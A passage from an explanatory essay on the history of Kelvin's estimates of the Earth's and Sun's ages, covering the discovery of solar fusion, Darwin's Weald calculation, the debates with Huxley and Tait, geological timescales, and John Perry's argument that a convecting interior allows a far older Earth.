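Kelvin said that the Earth's present shape did not rule out a crust 100 million years old, but that a crust 10 billion years old would have made the planet "something totally different from what it is". The argument was therefore evidence against the 10 billion years that geologists such as Ramsay had accepted, but it gave no reason to choose 100 million years over 300 million. Kelvin said the exact rate at which the Earth's rotation was slowing did not matter to his point, which was that conditions on Earth could not have stayed uniform.

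Two findings weakened the argument. Kelvin showed in an appendix to the lecture that the rate at which the Earth's rotation slows was very uncertain. If a little more than a foot of ice melted around both poles, the sea would rise by less than an inch, and the Earth, used as a clock, would lose a tenth of a second a year. Later the mathematician George Darwin, Charles's son, calculated how the Moon would affect a slightly viscous Earth. According to Geikie, he found that the day could have been only fifteen and a half hours long 46 million years ago. At Kelvin's rate, it would have been about nine minutes shorter than it is now.

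The viscosity also undermined Kelvin's inference from the Earth's shape, which is close to that of a spinning fluid. Kelvin assumed that a solid Earth keeps the shape it froze with, so he took this as a sign that it had been fluid not many million years ago. But if rock yields slowly under a steady force, the bulge sinks as the spin slows, and the planet always has roughly the shape that suits its present speed, whenever it solidified. Geophysicists now know that the rock of the Earth's mantle does flow in this way.

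### How the limit on the Sun fell

After Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported in 1903 that radium gives off heat, some physicists suggested that radioactivity powered the Sun. Bahcall explains that it does not, because the Sun is mostly hydrogen and contains little radioactive material. Radioactive decay also happens at the same rate at any temperature, while the output of stars seemed to depend strongly on how hot they are inside.

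The clue to the Sun's source of energy came in 1920, when the British chemist Francis Aston weighed atoms and found that four hydrogen nuclei are slightly heavier than the one helium nucleus they could form. By Albert Einstein's relation between mass and energy, the missing 0.7 per cent of the mass would be released as energy. Arthur Eddington, the leading British astrophysicist, saw the importance of this at once. In an address that August, *The Internal Constitution of the Stars* (Eddington, 1920), he still spoke of "our ignorance of the origin of a star's heat", but he proposed that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium. If the whole Sun were hydrogen, this would keep it shining for about 100 billion years.

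Eddington's wording came close to Kelvin's. In a passage that the website Today in Science History reproduces, he said that a star draws on a vast reservoir of energy "by means unknown to us", and that the Sun holds enough for 15 billion years. He apparently meant the old British billion, a million million, since the Sun would last 15 million million years if all its mass became energy.

In his 1926 book *The Internal Constitution of the Stars*, Eddington calculated that the heat stored inside the Sun would last 47 million years at most. Kelvin's arithmetic was therefore sound, since a Sun with no other source of energy would fade within tens of millions of years.

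Critics then argued that fusion in stars was impossible, because hydrogen nuclei repel each other and stars were not hot enough to force them together. Eddington answered that the helium on Earth must have formed somewhere, and told them "to go and find a hotter place". In 1928 George Gamow, a Russian-born physicist, used quantum mechanics to show that nuclei have a small chance of getting past this repulsion, which classical physics treats as a complete barrier. Hans Bethe used this result in 1939 to work out which reactions run in stars. In the Sun, hydrogen nuclei combine into helium in a series of steps. Bethe's estimate of the temperature at the Sun's centre was within 20 per cent of the modern value, 16 million degrees.

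These reactions also release neutrinos, particles that pass through the Sun almost unhindered, so detectors on Earth can pick them up directly from the core. Raymond Davis looked for them with 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid, in which a neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom into radioactive argon. His first results, in 1968, showed fewer neutrinos than Bahcall had predicted. Later experiments in Japan, Russia and Italy also found neutrinos from the Sun, with the energies that theory predicted, but again too few by a factor of two or three. The theory of the Sun was right, but neutrinos change type on the way, so most detectors missed some of them. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada confirmed this in 2001 and 2002 by counting all the types.

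Kelvin was right about the Sun's beginning. Contraction did heat it, until the centre was hot enough for fusion to start.

### Did Kelvin also assume too much about the Sun's interior?

The physicist Frank Tipler thinks that Kelvin's argument failed even on the physics of his own day. *Perry, Kelvin, and the age of the sun* (2012) objects that Kelvin assumed, without justification, that the Sun's density was nearly constant throughout. If the Sun had a small core squeezed almost to the size of a black hole, contraction alone could have powered it for as long as 10 trillion years. Such a core was consistent with nineteenth-century physics, so in Tipler's view Kelvin could have accepted the geologists' timescale and concluded that extremely dense objects exist.

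Kelvin had considered the density, though. In 1862 he raised his upper figure to allow for a dense centre, and in 1887 he judged that any probable distribution of density would add only a few million years. He had no measurement to support that judgement, and to that extent Tipler is right. But ordinary compression falls far short of what is needed. To keep the Sun shining for 4.6 billion years by contraction, a tenth of its mass would have to fit into a ball with a radius of about 28 kilometres. Nobody in the nineteenth century had evidence of matter nearly that dense, and the Sun has no such core. Tipler has found a gap in Kelvin's proof, but filling it with so dense a core would have been a stranger guess than an unknown source of energy.

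### Were the three arguments independent?

Agreement between calculations is good evidence only when wrong calculations would be unlikely to agree. In 1868 Kelvin put the age of the crust between 20 million and 400 million years. His outer limit for the Sun was 500 million years, and his argument from the Earth's rotation ruled out 1,000 million. An age of 100 million years fits all of these, but so does 50 million or 300 million. The solar and rotation arguments gave only upper limits, which are always consistent with each other. A conflict could come only from a lower limit, such as the time geologists thought the strata had needed to form.

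Kelvin's best estimates for the ages of the Sun and the Earth agreed less well than his ranges did. By 1887 he allowed the Sun about 20 million years, a fifth of his best estimate for the Earth. The two came close again only in 1897, when he cut the Earth's age to between 20 million and 40 million years.

Kelvin's calculations for the Sun and the cooling Earth were wrong for unrelated reasons. He did not know the Sun's main source of energy, and, as Perry argued in 1895, he did not account for heat being carried up from the Earth's deep interior. The diffusivity of Edinburgh rock does not affect how much heat a collapsing cloud releases, so the agreement between the two results, both tens of millions of years, is a coincidence. With modern values, Kelvin's methods still give 19 million years for the Sun and 24 million to 96 million for the Earth.

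The rotation argument was less independent of the cooling calculation than the Sun argument was. Both the rotation argument and the cooling calculation assumed that solid rock does not flow. If it does, the Earth's bulge can adjust to its spin, and the interior can carry heat upwards. The discovery that solid rock flows was therefore enough to undo both.

Kelvin also relied on the agreement of other people. When Perry questioned Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age in 1894, he told Tait that the argument from the Sun's heat was also "quite weak", because the Sun might have been dimmer in the past. (Astronomers now agree that it was, but not by nearly enough to turn 20 million years into billions.) Kelvin replied that Helmholtz, Newcomb and "another", meaning himself, were "inexorable" in refusing the Sun more than a few tens of millions of years. Newcomb, an American astronomer, had made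 his own calculation and got 18 million. But all three men had started from gravitational contraction, so an unknown source of energy would make all of them wrong. As long as Kelvin trusted the solar limit, he could refuse the geologists more time without finding any fault in Perry's argument about the Earth.

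## How did Darwin and the geologists respond?

In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin estimated that the sea had taken about 300 million years to wear down the Weald, a district of south-east England between the chalk hills of the North and South Downs. Kelvin's best estimate for the age of the whole Earth, published three years later, was a third of that.

### Darwin and the Weald

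The chalk of the two ranges once met in a dome over the Weald, and Darwin estimated how long the sea would have taken to remove it. The Downs are about 22 miles apart, and the missing rock was on average 1,100 feet thick. His calculation in the *Origin*, reproduced on the website Darwin Online, assumed that the sea wears back a 500-foot cliff by one inch a century. Twenty-two miles is 1,393,920 inches, so a cliff of that height would need about 139 million years to retreat across the district. Multiplying by 2.2, because the missing rock was 1,100 feet thick rather than 500, gives the figure he printed, 306,662,400 years.

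Darwin's nine-digit figure rests on a guessed rate of erosion. He admitted that nobody knew the rate and that he wanted only "some crude notion". The Oxford geologist John Phillips replied in 1860 that an inch a year was more reasonable, and that most observers would think even that too slow for all but the hardest coasts. His rate cuts the total to about 3 million years. Joseph Beete Jukes, in a student manual of 1862, thought Darwin's estimate might be a hundred times too great, but just as easily a hundred times too small, which would make the true figure 30 billion years. Darwin also attributed nearly all the erosion to the sea. He thought fresh water could have done little on such gentle slopes, but geologists soon came to believe that most of the erosion was due to rain and rivers, which wear down the whole surface at once.

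In the second edition, a few weeks later, Darwin conceded that an erosion rate of two or three inches a century might be safer. That would reduce his total to 150 or 100 million years, according to Darwin Online. He dropped the passage from the third edition in 1861, but Kelvin still quoted the first edition against him in 1862 and 1869. By modern dating, the youngest chalk is about 66 million years old, so Darwin's first-edition figure was at least four times too long.

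### Why natural selection needed time

Darwin believed that species change as small inherited differences accumulate, with the better-suited individuals leaving more offspring in each generation. He had no way to measure the rate, as he acknowledged in the fifth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1869), but he had indirect evidence that it was slow, because species had changed little since the last glacial period. The oldest fossils then known, from the Cambrian rocks, already included complicated animals, so his theory also required a very long history before them.

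In December 1868 Darwin asked his son George to look up how long ago Kelvin thought the crust had solidified. The "brevity of the world" troubled him because creatures must have lived for endless ages before the earliest known fossils, or else his views would be wrong, "which is impossible – Q.E.D." A few weeks later he wrote more seriously to James Croll, in a letter published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, that he was "greatly troubled at the short duration of the world" and that his theory required a very long period before the Cambrian.

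By then Darwin was also dealing with Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer and Kelvin's partner in the telegraph business, who had reviewed the *Origin* anonymously in the *North British Review* in 1867. Jenkin summarised Kelvin's case for a short past, but also argued that natural selection would not work well even with plenty of time. Suppose, he wrote, that a million creatures are born and ten thousand survive to breed. One of the million has a new advantage that doubles its chance of surviving to one in fifty. The advantage will still most likely die with its owner. If the creature survives, it has to mate with an ordinary one. Like nearly everyone at the time, Jenkin took offspring to be a blend of their parents, so the advantage would be halved in the children, quartered in the grandchildren and soon too small to matter.

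Together the two arguments put Darwin in a difficult position. Large, sudden variations could have sped up evolution to fit a short past, but they are rare, and Jenkin had shown that crossing would swamp them. Selection therefore had to work on the slight differences found in every generation, which was the slowest way. Darwin told his friend the botanist Joseph Hooker that Jenkin had given him much trouble but had been of more real use to him than any other reviewer. In the fifth edition he acknowledged the review and relied almost entirely on small individual differences.

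Jenkin was wrong about blending. Gregor Mendel's experiments, published in 1866 but unnoticed until 1900, showed that parents pass on hereditary units whole, so a rare variant is not diluted. Jenkin's point about chance was sound, since most single favourable mutations disappear early, but mutations recur, and large populations produce many of them.

Darwin never disputed Kelvin's physics. In the fifth edition of the *Origin*, he added Croll's estimate that 60 million years had passed since the Cambrian began, remarking that this "appears a very short period" for so much change and that Kelvin gave "a wide margin" for the age of the habitable world (Darwin Online). Croll had written to him arguing for a long span of time before the Cambrian, and Darwin replied in February 1869 that he found this "consolatory" (Darwin Correspondence Project). In April he told Alfred Russel Wallace, who had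 arrived at natural selection independently, that Kelvin's views had long been "one of my sorest troubles". In the sixth edition, of 1872, he called the shortage of time probably one of the gravest objections yet raised. He answered that nobody knew how fast species change in years. He also replied that many thinkers doubted anyone knew enough about the universe and the interior of the globe to judge the Earth's age safely, which was a good answer, though he had nothing to support it.

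Wallace instead proposed that evolution had been faster than Darwin assumed. In two articles in *Nature* in 1870, he argued that changes in the shape of the Earth's orbit had repeatedly altered the climate, and that each change had sped up evolution. He thought the last 60,000 years had been unusually calm, so naturalists who judged by the present were underestimating the usual pace. He put the start of the Cambrian about 24 million years ago, a tenth of Lyell's figure, leaving most of Kelvin's 100 million years for earlier evolution. He had no more direct evidence for his pace than Darwin had for a slower one.

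### Huxley, Kelvin and Tait

Geologists were slower than Darwin to take notice. Burchfield finds that most of them overlooked Kelvin's arguments for several years because he had put them in the language of physics. Andrew Ramsay, who accepted a figure of ten billion years in his 1867 conversation with Kelvin, also said, by Kelvin's later account, that he could no more judge physicists' reasons for limiting time than physicists could judge geologists' reasons for wanting it unlimited. Kelvin answered that Ramsay could understand the physics perfectly well if he gave his mind to it.

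In his Glasgow lecture of 1868 Kelvin went further and said that British popular geology was "in direct opposition to the principles of natural philosophy". Thomas Henry Huxley, a zoologist and Darwin's best-known defender, was president of the Geological Society of London, and he replied in his annual address of February 1869, published as *Geological Reform*. He cast himself as the geologists' attorney-general and argued that strict uniformitarians hardly existed any more and that geologists could accept Kelvin's limit anyway. If the rocks that contain traces of life are 100,000 feet thick, they could have formed in 100 million years at a thousandth of a foot a year, about 1/83 of an inch, and nobody could call that rate impossible. Biologists would have to follow the geologists, because "Biology takes her time from geology". Huxley said the only evidence that species change slowly was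 that they persist through thick deposits, so if the geological clock was wrong, naturalists need only suppose that species had changed faster.

Huxley argued that Kelvin's limit did no harm, and also that Kelvin had not proved it. He accepted the arithmetic but compared mathematics to a finely made mill, in which "what you get out depends upon what you put in". He asked whether the Earth was really "nothing but a cooling mass", and suggested that metals too hot to combine with oxygen 100 miles down might do so nearer the surface and give off new heat.

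Kelvin replied in Glasgow six weeks later with *Of Geological Dynamics*. To rebut the claim that geologists had never needed more than 100 million years, he quoted Darwin on the Weald, Jukes's figure of thirty thousand million years, and David Page's textbook description of time as an element "to which we can set no bounds". Huxley had proposed that ice building up at the poles since a warmer age might have sped up the Earth's rotation by more than the tides slowed it. Kelvin pointed out that astronomers observe a slowing, so if ice was speeding the Earth up as much as Huxley supposed, the tides must be slowing it six times as strongly as Kelvin had claimed. Heat from combining metals, he said, would only add to the heat that the rock gives up as it cools, and his limits were wide enough to cover that. He welcomed Huxley's remark about biology and drew a conclusion that Huxley had avoided.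 He argued that a short past could not disprove that species had changed, but that it "does seem sufficient to disprove" that natural selection had changed them.

Kelvin agreed with Huxley's sentence about the mill and the pea pods but denied that it applied to him. He had said how loose his data were and had made his results looser still. That was a fair reply, since Huxley had complained only of "loose data" and Kelvin's range of 20 million to 400 million years allowed for those. But Kelvin's calculation also depended on his picture of the Earth's interior, and widening the range for rock temperatures or diffusivities could not allow for a mistake in that picture. The two men came closest to the real fault in a footnote, where Kelvin asked whether the "prodigious" temperature that Huxley imagined 100 miles down meant that the interior was fluid, and added that if so, the idea "is to be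 rejected".

Tait, Kelvin's friend and co-author, then reviewed the whole quarrel in *Geological Time*, which he published anonymously (the editors of Darwin's letters identify him). He called Kelvin's work the death-blow of uniformitarianism and compared geologists who resented outside help to trade unionists attacking a strike-breaker. He defended mathematics as the only method that can state how far each of its conclusions can be trusted. He then reported Kelvin's figures of 98 million and 200 million years, but concluded that physics probably allowed geologists "some ten or fifteen millions". He did not show how he reached this lower figure, and he expected better data to reduce it further.

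Tait also asked how geologists would feel if physicists could show that, ten million years ago, rock a thousand feet down was red-hot. Kelvin's formula does not show this. With his preferred inputs, the gradient ten million years after solidification is about a sixteenth of a degree Fahrenheit per foot, so rock at that depth would be about 63 °F warmer than the surface. It would have been red-hot for only about the first 40,000 years.

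### How geologists settled on 100 million years

By 1869 some geologists were moving towards Kelvin's view. Archibald Geikie had told the Geological Society of Glasgow in 1868 that all the erosion recorded in the rocks could have happened several times over in 100 million years. He and Croll used measurements of the mud in rivers. The Mississippi carries away enough to lower the land it drains by a foot in about 6,000 years. At that rate North America, then thought to average about 750 feet above the sea, would disappear in 4.5 million years. Geologists had once thought erosion so slow that it needed endless time, but these measurements made it seem fast enough to fit within Kelvin's limit. Erosion rates alone don't give the Earth's age, however, because land rises while rivers wear it down, and some land has risen many times.

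The most common way to estimate the Earth's age was to divide the total thickness of the sedimentary rocks by the rate at which sediment collects. Phillips had done this in 1860, before Kelvin had published any limit. Using a thickness of 72,000 feet and a rate based on the mud of the Ganges, he got 96 million years, though he thought the true figure might be as low as 38 million. Later calculations used other thicknesses and rates. In 1899 John Joly, a professor at Trinity College Dublin, instead revived a suggestion that the astronomer Edmond Halley had made in 1715. He assumed that the oceans began as fresh water and that rivers had been carrying salt into them ever since, and he estimated the oceans' age by dividing the amount of sodium in the sea by the amount that arrives each year.

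| Author and year | What had to accumulate | Assumed rate | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips, 1860 | 72,000 feet of rock | 1 foot in 1,332 years | 96 million years |
| Wallace, 1880 | 177,200 feet of rock | 1 foot in 158 years | 28 million years |
| Geikie, 1892 | 100,000 feet of rock | 1 foot in 730 to 6,800 years | 73 to 680 million years |
| Joly, 1899 | 14,150 million million tons of sodium | 157 million tons a year | 90 million years |

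Wallace got his 28 million years by assuming that rivers lower all the land by a foot in 3,000 years and that the debris settles within 30 miles of the coast. That strip covers a nineteenth of the land's area, so the layers pile up nineteen times as fast as the land wears away. If he had spread the same debris over the whole sea floor, the same rocks would have taken about 1.3 billion years to form. The data didn't require him to choose the strip, and Kelvin's limit was a strong reason to prefer an answer below 100 million. That limit could not have influenced Phillips, but everyone who came after him knew what answer the physicists expected.

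The method had deeper faults too. A gap in the strata may represent more time than the layers on either side. Geologists also kept finding thicker deposits, and by the middle of the twentieth century the British geologist Arthur Holmes put the total thickness of strata since the Cambrian began at more than 400,000 feet. Even a correct answer would have given only the age of the rocks with plentiful fossils, about 540 million years, and left out the much longer time before the Cambrian. Geikie's slowest rate gave a result near 540 million years.

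Joly's arithmetic was sound, but the sea does not keep its sodium. Some of it ends up in beds of rock salt, some stays in water trapped in mud, and some goes into the rock of the sea floor, where sea water reacts with hot lava. The sea loses sodium about as fast as rivers supply it, so dividing the sea's sodium by the yearly supply gives roughly how long a sodium atom stays in the water. The result would be much the same for an ocean of almost any age. Joly had left out the loss of sodium, much as Kelvin had left out a way for heat to come up from below.

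### The geologists refuse 20 million years

Geologists accepted 100 million years, but the physicists then lowered their estimates. By 1887 Kelvin allowed the Sun only 20 million years. In 1893 Clarence King, the first director of the United States Geological Survey, used new measurements of melting rock to estimate the Earth's age at 24 million years, and Kelvin came to accept a similar figure. Geikie had already rebelled in 1892, when he was president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He said he could hardly doubt that there was a flaw in the physical argument, though he did not pretend to know where. He thought that some assumption was wrong or that "some consideration has been left out of sight".

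Geikie had evidence for his position. A younger, hotter Earth should have had fiercer storms, stronger tides and more violent eruptions. Yet the oldest sediments he knew, such as the sandstones of north-west Scotland, had settled as quietly as modern ones and had buried an old land surface of hills and valleys intact. Kelvin had argued that his short timescale explained why ancient rocks are so folded and altered, but Geikie could point to ancient rocks that were not folded or altered.

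Lord Salisbury, a former prime minister who would soon hold the office again, used the conflict in the opposite way, as an argument against natural selection. As president of the British Association, he devoted much of his address at Oxford in August 1894 to the theory's weaknesses. He said that on the physicists' figures, the jellyfish that was to be the ancestor of mankind would have been "dissipated in steam" long before it had the chance to vary to advantage. He accepted that Darwin had disposed of the belief that species never change, and Huxley emphasized this concession when he seconded the vote of thanks. Like Jenkin, Salisbury treated Kelvin's limit as a fact that biology had to fit, and he did not ask whether the evidence might count against the limit. The speech provoked Perry into re-examining the cooling calculation that autumn.

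Biologists grew bolder after that. In 1896, the Oxford zoologist Edward Poulton told the British Association that biologists did not have to accept geologists' estimates of the time available for evolution. Most of the main groups of animals already existed in the Cambrian, and the differences between them are far greater than any that have evolved since, so he argued that the time before the Cambrian must have been much longer than the time after it. Darwin had reasoned the same way, and correctly. Poulton could show that 20 million years was too short, but he could not calculate the right figure without knowing the rate of evolution.

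Historians disagree about how Kelvin's pressure affected geology. Leonard Wilson, as Burchfield reports, thinks Kelvin damaged the subject and left a generation unsure of its principles. R. H. Dott thinks Kelvin was right to attack a doctrine that amounted to perpetual motion, and that he prepared the way for an evolutionary history of the Earth. Burchfield is nearer to Dott, but holds that Kelvin pushed geologists too far on the question of time. Burchfield seems right. Before 1862 a geologist could write "infinite" without giving a calculation, and the demand for calculations led to the estimates from river measurements, stacked strata and Joly's sodium. But geologists then used Kelvin's limit to decide which of their own answers to believe. Even in 1899, when Geikie again insisted that the physicists must be wrong, he said that 100 million years would be enough for the stratified rocks,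 though he did not object to paleontologists asking for more.

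## What did John Perry find wrong with the calculation?

Geikie suspected in 1892 that the physicists had left something out, and two years later the engineer John Perry identified a possible omission. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the deep Earth no faster than through rock from Edinburgh. Perry showed that if heat moves faster at depth, by convection or any other means, the temperature gradient that miners measure would fit a far older Earth.

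Perry came from the north of Ireland and studied at Queen's University in Belfast, where Kelvin's brother James taught him engineering. He taught in a school for four years, went to Glasgow as Kelvin's assistant, and within a year was professor of engineering in Tokyo. According to American Scientist, he remained fond of Kelvin all his life. By 1894 he was a professor in London, where he pushed for mathematics to be taught more concretely and helped make graph paper cheap enough for schools.

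Perry first tried to persuade Kelvin privately, in person and by letter, without success. He then published his criticism in *Nature* on 3 January 1895. He wrote that friends interested in geology had sometimes asked him to criticise Kelvin's calculation, and that he had usually told them it was "hopeless" to expect a mistake in it. He questioned Kelvin's assumptions rather than his arithmetic.

### A thin lid over a stirred interior

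In Kelvin's model, the temperature gradient near the Earth's surface falls because the cooled outer layer keeps thickening. After a few billion years, that layer would be hundreds of kilometres thick and the gradient would be far lower than the one measured today.

Perry looked for something that would stop the skin from thickening. If only the outer 50 kilometres or so of the Earth stay still, the material below can move. Material touching the underside of this outer layer loses heat, becomes denser and sinks, and hotter material rises to replace it. The underside therefore stays nearly as hot as the deep interior. Heat still has to cross the outer layer by conduction, so geophysicists call it a conducting lid. The temperature gradient in the lid is the interior temperature divided by the lid's thickness, so it can fall only as fast as the whole interior cools.

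England and his colleagues compared Kelvin's Earth to a turkey in a freezer and Perry's to a turkey-sized bottle of hot cider. The cider keeps churning, so only the glass, a few millimetres thick, slows the loss of heat.

The table gives rough, illustrative figures for both models, which are not Perry's own. In each, the Earth's interior starts 1,300 °C hotter than its surface, and the rock has a thermal diffusivity of one square millimetre per second. In the second model, a lid 50 kilometres thick covers a perfectly mixed globe with the same heat capacity per cubic metre as the lid.

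| Time since the Earth solidified | Gradient in Kelvin's Earth (°C per km) | Gradient above a stirred interior (°C per km) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million years | 26 | 26 |
| 100 million years | 13 | 25 |
| 1 billion years | 4 | 19 |
| 2 billion years | 3 | 14 |
| 3 billion years | 2 | 11 |

The two models agree until the cooled skin in Kelvin's model is as thick as the lid, at about 25 million years. After that, the gradient falls faster in Kelvin's model. It drops below 15 °C per kilometre in less than 80 million years, but with a convecting interior beneath the lid it stays above 15 for nearly 2 billion. The gradient on the continents is typically 25 to 30, and the 15 to 20 that Davies gives is usual only in old, cold regions. A thinner lid gives a steeper gradient at the same age, and with a 30-kilometre lid the gradient would still be about 26 after a billion years. England and his colleagues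 find that with a 50-kilometre lid the measurements fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

### Why faster transport means an older Earth

Faster heat transport inside the Earth lengthens Kelvin's estimate because he knew only the temperature gradient at the surface, which falls as the Earth cools, and inferred the age from that. If he had known how much heat the Earth had lost in total, faster transport would have shortened the estimate, because a body that moves heat faster also cools faster.

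Suppose that the rock below a thin skin conducts heat ten times as well as the skin. At any given age, heat then reaches the surface about 3.2 (√10) times as fast as in Kelvin's Earth. All of that heat has to pass through the skin, so the skin's temperature gradient is also 3.2 times as steep. The gradient falls with the square root of time, so it takes ten times as long to reach the value we measure today. A planet that Kelvin's method would date at 100 million years would be a billion years old.

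The stirred Earth loses more heat than Kelvin's. It can keep doing so because it draws on heat from its whole interior, whereas Kelvin's Earth has lost only about 3 per cent of its heat after 98 million years.

We can check whether the Earth's interior holds enough heat to last with a back-of-envelope calculation, which is not a published result. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and rock gives up roughly 1,000 joules per kilogram for each degree it cools, so cooling the whole planet by one degree releases about 6 × 10²⁷ joules. England and his colleagues put radioactive heating at about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which they say is half of what the Earth now loses. The total loss is then about 4 × 10¹³ watts, or 1.3 × 10²¹ joules a year. At that rate, one degree of cooling supplies nearly 5 million years of heat loss, and an interior 1,300 °C hotter than the surface holds enough heat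 for about 6 billion years.

This calculation is rough. The Earth lost heat faster when it was hotter, which shortens the time. But the deep interior is much hotter than 1,300 °C and radioactive decay replaces some of the lost heat, and both of these lengthen it. Still, the calculation shows that heat stored since the Earth's formation could sustain today's heat flow for billions of years, provided something carries it up to the lid.

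The simple lid model does not describe the Earth's actual history, either. After 2 billion years its interior has cooled to about 700 °C above the surface temperature, whereas the upper mantle today is still at about 1,300 °C. But Perry needed only one physically possible counterexample to refute Kelvin's claim that an Earth older than 400 million years was incompatible with the measured gradient.

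### The exchange in *Nature*

Perry's first paper contained several such counterexamples, in which the inside of the Earth conducts heat better than the surface rock. For an upper layer with constant properties over an interior with different ones, he found that Kelvin's age must be multiplied by the ratio of the interior's conductivity to the layer's, and by the same ratio for heat capacity per unit of volume.

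Perry put numbers into the formula using measurements by the physicist Robert Weber, which seemed to show that rock conducts heat 75 per cent better for every 100 °C of heating. He thought this plausible because metals conduct worse as they get hotter, and from what was known about electricity he expected rock to do the opposite. At 4,000 °C, rock would then conduct 30 times as well as at the surface and hold 14½ times as much heat per kilogram. He allowed a further factor of three for the greater density at depth. Together the three factors multiply Kelvin's age by about 1,300, giving 130 billion years, a result Kelvin repeated with two exclamation marks.

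He also had a proper objection, which he had made in a letter to Perry in December 1894. If the properties of rock depend on its temperature, they change gradually through the cooled layer. Perry's formula had them jump at the bottom of that layer to the values for the hottest rock, which exaggerates the age.

Perry accepted this and corrected it within weeks. In *On the Age of the Earth*, the second of his three papers, he solved the problem of a cooling sphere whose conductivity and heat capacity vary with temperature in any way, as long as they stay proportional to each other. Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English mathematician and electrical engineer, had shown him that the equation becomes linear under certain circumstances, which makes it much easier to solve. In Perry's example, each property rises by 50 per cent of its surface value for every 100 °C, so at 4,000 °C it is 21 times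 its surface value. The old formula uses that figure and multiplies the age by 21 × 21, or 441. The corrected solution uses the average over the whole temperature range, which is 11 times the surface value, so it multiplies the age by 11 × 11, or 121, and still gives 12 billion years.

Kelvin replied on 7 March in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, citing new measurements. In January Weber had sent him unpublished results from improved experiments on five kinds of rock. The conductivity of basalt and marble hardly changed with temperature, while that of rock salt, quartz and anhydrite fell by 19 to 44 per cent per 100 °C. Kelvin had begun his own experiments and already found that slate and sandstone probably conduct less well when hot, and he thought the same was almost proved for granite. He agreed that the heat capacity of rock rises with temperature, but said Perry had assumed a rate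 of increase about five times what other physicists had measured up to 1,300 °C.

Kelvin was right that hot rock conducts less well, as modern measurements confirm, so Weber's first figures could not have rescued the geologists.

In the same reply Kelvin lowered his own estimate. He said he had chosen 7,000 °F, a high figure for melting rock, because he was anxious not to make the Earth too young. Laboratory work for Clarence King's survey had since shown that diabase, a rock similar to basalt, melts between 1,100 and 1,170 °C. Putting the lower temperature into the formula cut the age to a little under 10 million years. Pressure raises the melting point at depth, and allowing for that brought the age back up to about 24 million years, King's estimate, which Kelvin now broadly accepted. He ended by quoting King's view that the agreement between the ages of the Earth and the Sun put the burden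 of proof on anyone who held to the "vaguely vast age" of the geologists.

Kelvin did not discuss a fluid interior in his reply. He treated Perry's layers purely as a question about the conductivity of rock, and on that question he had won. At least one contemporary agreed. *On the Age of the World*, an article in the *Geological Magazine* the same year, judged it "almost certain" that the evidence did not support Perry's hypothesis, and warned geologists that they would have even less time than before.

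Perry's third paper, in April, returned to his original argument, which he said did not depend on whether Weber's figures were correct. He had never offered any of his ages as the true one, and he doubted that a physicist could calculate one, because too many different pictures of the interior were possible and each gave a different answer. Heat might move faster through the interior because of iron and other metals at depth, which conduct better than rock. It might also do so because of liquid in a honeycombed interior, much like the one Kelvin had described in 1862, or because of the latent heat that such liquid released as it froze. Perry also noted, in support of deep cooling, that some geologists thought the crust had folded more than it could have if, as Kelvin's model implied, practically no cooling had yet reached below 120 miles.

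Perry also examined Kelvin's other two arguments. The one from the Earth's rotation failed because a solid planet slowly changes its shape, as King, George Darwin and a clergyman named Maxwell Close had already pointed out. The limit on the Sun's age would rise if the Sun had once shone less brightly, or if meteors had fed it. Kelvin's upper limits from the three arguments were 1,000, 400 and 500 million years. Perry concluded that if the fossil experts had good reasons to ask for more time, nothing in physics ruled out four times the largest of these, or 4 billion years. That is closer to the truth than any other physicist's limit of the time, but Perry meant it only as what physics allowed. On physics alone, he still thought the probable age was much lower than any of Kelvin's three limits.

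Kelvin did not take the matter up again in *Nature*. Wilson (2007), the historian who thinks that Kelvin damaged geology, says that Kelvin avoided discussing Perry's criticisms. In an 1897 address to the Victoria Institute, a body that defended religion against science, Kelvin instead gave a long account of how the molten Earth had solidified from the inside outwards. Wilson thinks Kelvin meant this account to seal off the interior heat from the crust, and that his belief in a created universe inspired it. But Kelvin had already given physical arguments in 1862 that the Earth froze from the bottom up, more than thirty years before Perry's criticisms, which counts against the idea that he came up with the account to avoid them.

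### Rigid for hours, fluid for millions of years

Kelvin thought he had ruled out a moving interior because the tides showed that the Earth is about as stiff as steel. Perry answered that the tides test the Earth for only a few hours at a time. Rock might resist a force that reverses twice a day and still give way to one that pushes in the same direction for a million years. He told Kelvin that passages in mines gradually close up, and that the crust wrinkles and breaks under forces that act for a long time.

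Perry admitted that solid rock is not like cobbler's wax, but added that "10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great". He had chosen an example that Kelvin would recognise. Kelvin was fond of a demonstration with this wax, which shoemakers used on their thread. He floated corks on water in a glass cylinder, covered them with a layer of the wax and laid bullets on top. For days nothing seemed to happen. After six months the corks and bullets had entered the wax from opposite sides, and after a year the corks lay on top and the bullets at the bottom.

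Kelvin used the wax to make sense of the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. The ether had to be springy enough to transmit very rapid vibrations but soft enough for the Earth to move through it. So Kelvin already accepted that one substance can behave as a solid over short times and a fluid over long ones, but he did not apply the idea to rock.

Geophysicists have since measured how easily the mantle flows. Scandinavia is still rising by up to about a centimetre a year, because the ice sheet that pressed it down melted some 10,000 years ago and the mantle is flowing back underneath. The rate implies a viscosity, or resistance to flow, of around 10²¹ pascal-seconds, several million million times that of pitch. Dividing the viscosity by the stiffness of the rock gives the time over which the mantle changes from springing back to flowing, which is a few hundred years.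 Tides last only hours, so Kelvin was right that the Earth responds to them as if it were as stiff as steel. But the mantle flows over a billion years, which is millions of times longer than it takes to change from one behaviour to the other.

Even slow-moving rock carries heat through the mantle much faster than conduction does. At 3 centimetres a year, rock crosses the mantle's 2,900 kilometres in about 100 million years. Heat would take more than 80 billion years to travel that far by conduction.

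Perry did not describe this process in full. England and his colleagues credit him with seeing that the mantle could be rigid at short times and fluid at long ones, and his remark about wax supports this. But in his April paper he thought that there were probably no great masses of liquid left inside the Earth, and he imagined convection mainly in molten rock that had since frozen, whereas in the modern account the solid mantle itself convects. In the same paper, he used the slow yielding of solid rock to counter Kelvin's argument from the Earth's rotation.

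### From mantle currents to moving plates

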